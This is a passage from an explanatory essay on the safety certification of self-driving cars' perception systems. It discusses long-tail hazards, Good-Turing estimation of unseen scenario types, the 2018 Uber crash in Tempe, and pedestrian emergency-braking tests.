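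The gap matters less when a driver is watching, because the acceptable failure rate is higher. For a lane-keeping system it might be one failure in 1,000 hours, which a carmaker can demonstrate with about 3,000 hours of failure-free driving. At Level 3 the acceptable rate is several powers of ten lower, so the carmaker cannot test the whole car for long enough and has to derive requirements for each sensor.

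A company can therefore follow every clause of ISO/PAS 8800 with a target that nobody has derived from the risk on the road. Salay and colleagues' template shows how to derive the target from that risk for a single detector. BMW's framework extends the derivation to several sensors, their shared weaknesses and the resulting injuries.

Werling and colleagues report that BMW's cars in use are operating "within the expected norms", but they don't give the number of hours, emergency stops or misses. One of their examples also misprints the three sensors' miss rates as 1, 2 and 3 in 10,000, ten times lower than the 1, 2 and 3 in 1,000 given by the formula beside them. This error would make a voting system that multiplies two of the rates look 100 times safer.

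## Failures that testing had not covered

BMW's engineers work from a list of dangerous scenarios, and a runtime monitor applies a list of rules. The most serious objection to certifying perception is that such lists are never complete, and the missing entries may account for most of the risk. Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, has made this argument since 2018.

### Few types of surprise or many

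In a talk at a NASA workshop, *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018), he calls a dangerous situation that developers did not anticipate a "surprise". He supposes that a self-driving car meets one surprise per million miles and that its developers test it for a billion miles. They record about 1,000 surprises and fix the cause of each. How much safer the car becomes depends on how many types of surprise exist:

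| | Few types | Many types |
|---|---|---|
| Types of surprise | 100 | 100,000 |
| How often each type occurs | Once in 100 million miles | Once in 100 billion miles |
| Types that appear in the test | All, about ten times each | About 1%, nearly all of them once |
| Distance between surprises after the fixes | Very long, with luck | 1.01 million miles |

With many types, a billion miles of testing and about 1,000 repairs improve the car by 1%. An assessor could reasonably dismiss each remaining type as negligible, but the 99,000 together leave the car almost as dangerous as it was before. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed when this much of its weight is in rare events. Mobileye describes the hard cases in driving as a long tail.

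Simulation does not remove the problem, because someone has to decide what to simulate. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, imagine a company that simulates 10 billion miles using events from 100 million miles of recorded driving. An event that happens on average once in 100 million miles has a 37% chance of being absent from those recordings. If it is absent, the simulation won't include it unless someone thinks to add it.

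*Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation* (2019), extracts on Koopman's Safe Autonomy blog from a paper he wrote with Kane and Black, warns that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that a system that passes a set of tests is free only of the errors those tests can find.

Koopman and Wagner apply the argument to ISO 21448. If triggering conditions have a heavy tail, a company may not be able to afford to find enough unknown hazardous scenarios, even if all its evidence about the known ones is good. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) argue more broadly that the industry's safety standards concentrate on hazards someone has specifically identified.

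### Enough instead of everything

A safety case does not need a complete list of hazardous scenarios. ISO 21448 requires developers to show, with sufficient confidence, that the remaining risk from unknown hazardous scenarios meets the acceptance criteria, according to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024). The standard gives 16 methods for evaluating that risk but sets no limit on the number of hazardous scenarios or their probability, as *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) points out.

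Koopman accepts much of this reply. In his 2026 essay *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, he writes that safety has always depended on catching enough rare cases that people will accept the remaining risk, not on catching all of them. He thinks robotaxis are "easily a decade away" from that point, if they can reach it at all.

Koopman and Wagner propose a way to release a car despite the uncertainty. The company would test as much as is practical, follow sound engineering practice, and then collect evidence from cars in use, including near misses. If near misses are much more common than crashes, engineers can find and correct many causes before anyone is hurt. The company also needs a strong safety culture so that it doesn't release a poor product with a promise to repair it later.

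This reply works better for failures that show up in a car's log. A car that brakes late for a cyclist logs a near miss, but if the radar network never reports the woman beside the lorry and she jumps back in time, the log may contain nothing unusual. Blizzards and Halloween costumes, the examples given in Safe Autonomy, could also expose the same weakness in thousands of cars on one evening, before the company can send out a fix.

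Robotaxis can also request help from a remote human assistant. Koopman regards this as necessary for now, but points out that the car has to detect when it needs help, and that the assistant may need tens of seconds to understand the scene. If the network misses a pedestrian two seconds away, that failure will not trigger a request, and the assistant would probably be too late even if it did.

Another reply comes from scenario testing. In *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) use the coupon collector's problem to calculate how many scenarios a test needs before it probably contains every scenario type. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) instead starts with the size of a dataset and calculates the frequency above which the dataset contains every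 type, at a stated confidence.

A large dataset of recorded scenarios can miss many rare types, which together are much more common than any one of them. About 300,000 scenarios give a 95% chance of including any particular type that makes up one scenario in 100,000. But if there are also 1,000 types that each make up one in a million, the dataset would miss about 740 of them, and together these would turn up about once in 1,350 scenarios.

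### Estimating the unseen part

Developers can estimate that total by counting how often each type of surprise recurs. Alan Turing devised the rule while working on the Enigma code, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. Chang, Grabchak and Zhang (2025), in *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator*, give the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next observation is of a new type as

f₁/n,

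where n is the number of observations and f₁ is the number of types that occurred exactly once. If a test fleet has recorded 2,000 surprises and 300 of them are of a type seen only once, the next surprise has roughly a 300/2,000 = 15% chance of being of a new type.

This works because exactly 300 of the 2,000 surprises in the record are of a type that does not occur among the other 1,999. So 15% of the surprises would have been new to someone who had seen all the others.

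Chang and colleagues also describe a 95% confidence interval, which is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 × √(f₁ + 2f₂)/n, where f₂ is the number of types seen exactly twice. If 100 types occurred twice, the interval runs from 12.8% to 17.2%. If no type had been seen only once, the estimate would be zero, but another of their intervals, meant for small counts, would still reach up to 0.18%.

Suppose the fleet encountered its 2,000 surprises over 10 million km, or one every 5,000 km. If the developers fix every type they have seen, and every fix works, 15% of the surprises remain. The car would then encounter one about every 33,000 km, which is still far too often if many surprises end in a crash.

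The rule also distinguishes Koopman's two cases. With 100 types, almost every type recurs and the estimate is close to zero. With 100,000 types, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises are of a type seen only once, so the estimate is 99%. A company that keeps such a record therefore doesn't have to assume that its tail is heavy or light. An assessor could also ask to see the count.

In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) brought the method into software testing, where programs called fuzzers try huge numbers of generated inputs. He tested it on six programs for a total of 8.2 months and found the estimates reasonably accurate. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) adds that if a fuzzer has found no error, the estimate is an upper limit on the chance that the next input will expose one.

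For a perception system that has not yet failed, a direct count of failures gives a much tighter limit on the failure rate than the Good-Turing estimate does. If a detector finds the pedestrian in all of a million encounters, and 100 types of encounter occurred only once, the direct count (the 3/T rule) gives a limit of three in a million, while Good-Turing gives one in 10,000. The Good-Turing estimate is more useful after developers have found and fixed failures, because the direct count then has to start again.

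### When the estimate fails on the road

The rule treats the observations as independent random draws from the conditions the car will meet later. Road testing often breaks this assumption. A fleet that keeps driving the same route sees the same types, so the estimate falls even though the rest of the city remains untested. A new city, another season or a new kind of vehicle changes the conditions. Deliberate testing also distorts the count, because engineers who look for unusual cases record more of them than ordinary driving would. Böhme calls this adaptive bias, and his estimates held up well despite it, but he tested programs, where a fuzzer can run millions of inputs.

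Bad weather can make the record of surprises look more complete than it is. Suppose 200 of the 2,000 surprises came from one snowstorm, which produced 40 types that did not occur on any other day. None of them counts as a type seen once, because each was seen five times during the storm. If the developers instead count each of these types once for the whole storm, they have 340 types seen once among 1,840 observations, and the estimate rises from 15% to 18.5%.

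The estimate depends even more on what counts as a type. The woman beside the lorry could belong to "pedestrian", to "pedestrian beside a vehicle" or to "person in a dark coat beside a white lorry at dusk". The estimate rises as the types get narrower, from near zero with the broadest types to 100% when every scene is its own type. Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues (2024), in *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving*, found no generally accepted definition of an edge case and no threshold for how rare one has to be, so two companies could report very different figures from the same recordings.

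*Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) measured how many scenario classes were covered by 1,104 hours of simulated driving, divided into 113,767 segments. The drives covered over 90% of the possible classes when segments were sorted by features relevant to pedestrians, but only 26% when sorted by every feature in the scheme, which left 3,702 classes unseen. In an intermediate scheme, 15 of the 175 observed classes contained about three quarters of the segments. This pattern matches Koopman's argument, although the simulator's designers decided how often each kind of scene would occur.

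Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, extend the rule to conditions that appear in a dataset fewer than a set number of times, such as five. Using data from wearable motion sensors, they estimate that about 95% of what the system would meet in use falls below that limit. The figure comes from a deliberately fine division of the data into conditions. It also excludes unseen conditions, because they took each condition's share of the data as its probability, so a condition that never appeared has a probability of zero.

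For perception, the most useful definition would group all the scenes that one repair fixes. Developers can't know these groups in advance. For example, retraining on recordings of people beside lorries might also help with people beside buses, but developers would have to test that.

The rule also gives a surprise that scratches a bumper the same weight as one that kills someone. Pal and colleagues suggest weighting each type by its consequences, but developers can do this only for types they have seen. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) explains that no such estimate works for every possible distribution, so developers have to assume something about the tail, which nobody has observed.

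### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash for the US government and reported on it in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (NTSB, 2019). According to the NTSB's summary, the road was dry and lit by street lamps. The car combined radar, lidar and a camera.

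In the fatal Uber self-driving car crash, radar detected the pedestrian in good time, 5.6 seconds before the impact and before she entered the car's lane, but the system classified her as a vehicle, according to Fortune's (2019) report on the NTSB's findings. Over the next few seconds, the classification alternated between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* explains that when the system classified her as a vehicle or bicycle, it predicted that she would move along the neighbouring lane in the same direction as the car.

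Each change also reset the tracking, according to *Blind Spot*, a summary by the education company DeepLearning.AI. Radar barely registers the speed of someone crossing the road, so the software has to compare the person's successive positions to detect sideways movement. Each reset discarded those positions.

WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* reports that the system recognised, 1.2 seconds before the impact, that a bicycle was moving into the car's path. The car was travelling at about 43 mph (69 km/h), so it was then about 23 metres away. Braking at 8 metres per second squared, it would have needed all of that distance to stop, even with no delay. When the radar first registered the pedestrian, the car was about 107 metres away and could have stopped with gentle braking of 1.7 metres per second squared.

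A test that counts missed objects might not have revealed the problem, since the system detected an object where Herzberg was but mislabeled it and predicted its path incorrectly. The NTSB found that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians" (quoted in Streetsblog, 2019).

It isn't clear whether a trained model caused this. *Blind Spot* describes a "model" that used closeness to a crosswalk to recognise pedestrians, while IEEE Spectrum says the system could not classify anyone as a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. Both descriptions would fit a trained network or a rule written by a programmer.

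The car was being tested on an established route, which it was driving for the second time that night. The operator behind the wheel was the safeguard, but Tempe police concluded that she was watching a television show, and she braked only after the impact. Koopman argued in a talk later that year that people in the road and failures of immature technology are to be expected, so a company that tests on public roads has to show that its driver is alert and has time to react.

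The Uber crash is not evidence against any known safety certificate. The preliminary version of ISO 21448 appeared a year later, and ISO/PAS 8800 more than six years later. After the crash, the NTSB asked federal regulators to create a process for reviewing automated test cars before they use public roads, according to METRO Magazine's *'Inadequate safety culture' to blame for Uber's automated vehicle crash* (2019).

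The Tempe crash is also weak evidence for a heavy tail of rare situations, because people cross roads away from crosswalks every day and any record of street scenes would have contained many examples. The crash supports a simpler form of the objection, that developers can leave even a common situation off their list.

### Emergency braking and reflective clothing

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, tested three 2023 production cars, which Automotive Dive names as the Honda CR-V, Mazda CX-5 and Subaru Forester. Its researchers drove each car towards a pedestrian dummy at 25 mph (40 km/h). They did this with no road lighting and with 10 and 20 lux on the crosswalk, according to Safety+Health. The dummy wore white clothes, black clothes, black clothes with reflective strips, or a highly reflective jacket with black trousers, according to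 Autobody News' *Pedestrian Safety Gear Fails to Aid Automated Crash Prevention*.

Two of the three cars hit the dummy in most of their runs. Carsales reports that some systems did worse when the dummy wore reflective strips than when it wore all black. The strips would help a human driver. The third car did better, so the failure is not inevitable with current sensors.

The Subaru detects pedestrians with a pair of cameras, while the Honda and Mazda combine a camera with a radar, so at least one of the two cars that failed had a radar. Reflective strips return visible light and should make little difference to a radar, but the radar's echo is not enough if the camera has to confirm that an object is a person before the car brakes, as in SMIRK. The experiment measured only how each car behaved, so it can't show whether this happened, whether a trained network was involved, or whether the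 manufacturers had tested such clothing themselves.

IIHS also reports in *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) that pedestrian emergency braking reduces pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but has a negligible effect on dark roads. Most fatal pedestrian crashes happen at night. Kidd, an IIHS researcher, calls the technology "amazing" but also "nascent" (quoted in Streetsblog, 2025).

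This result doesn't contradict a certificate either, because when these cars were built, no US federal safety standard required pedestrian emergency braking, and the experiment did not assess a safety case. The outside test still exposed a serious weakness with only twelve combinations of clothing and light, which any developer could have listed. Koopman's team once found a weakness like the one SMIRK showed with its construction worker, in a perception system that had trouble with people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor construction zones.

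Both failures involved ordinary people in ordinary clothes or places. This is consistent with the argument about rare conditions, because common weaknesses come to light first. A fleet would have to fix most of them and drive much further before rare ones accounted for most of its recorded failures.

### School buses and failed repairs

Koopman's essay cites a more recent case. Wired reported in March 2026 that a school district had tried to help Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, train its cars to stop for school buses, but that the attempt did not work. Waymo's cars carry cameras, lidar and radar. Koopman does not say whether the cars failed to recognise the buses or recognised them and drove on, so the case is not clear evidence of a perception failure. He also mentions recent recalls but names no filing or cause, and he does not connect the school-bus case with any certificate.

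He uses the case to argue that retraining may not remove a known weakness. He speculates that end-to-end networks, in which no separate part handles buses, are harder to correct.

Failed repairs would also change the Good-Turing calculation, which was based on developers successfully fixing every known type of surprise. If one fix in ten fails, the share of surprises that remains is 15% plus a tenth of the other 85%, or 23.5%. The car in the example would then meet a surprise about every 21,000 km instead of every 33,000 km, and more than a third of those surprises would be of a type its developers had already seen.
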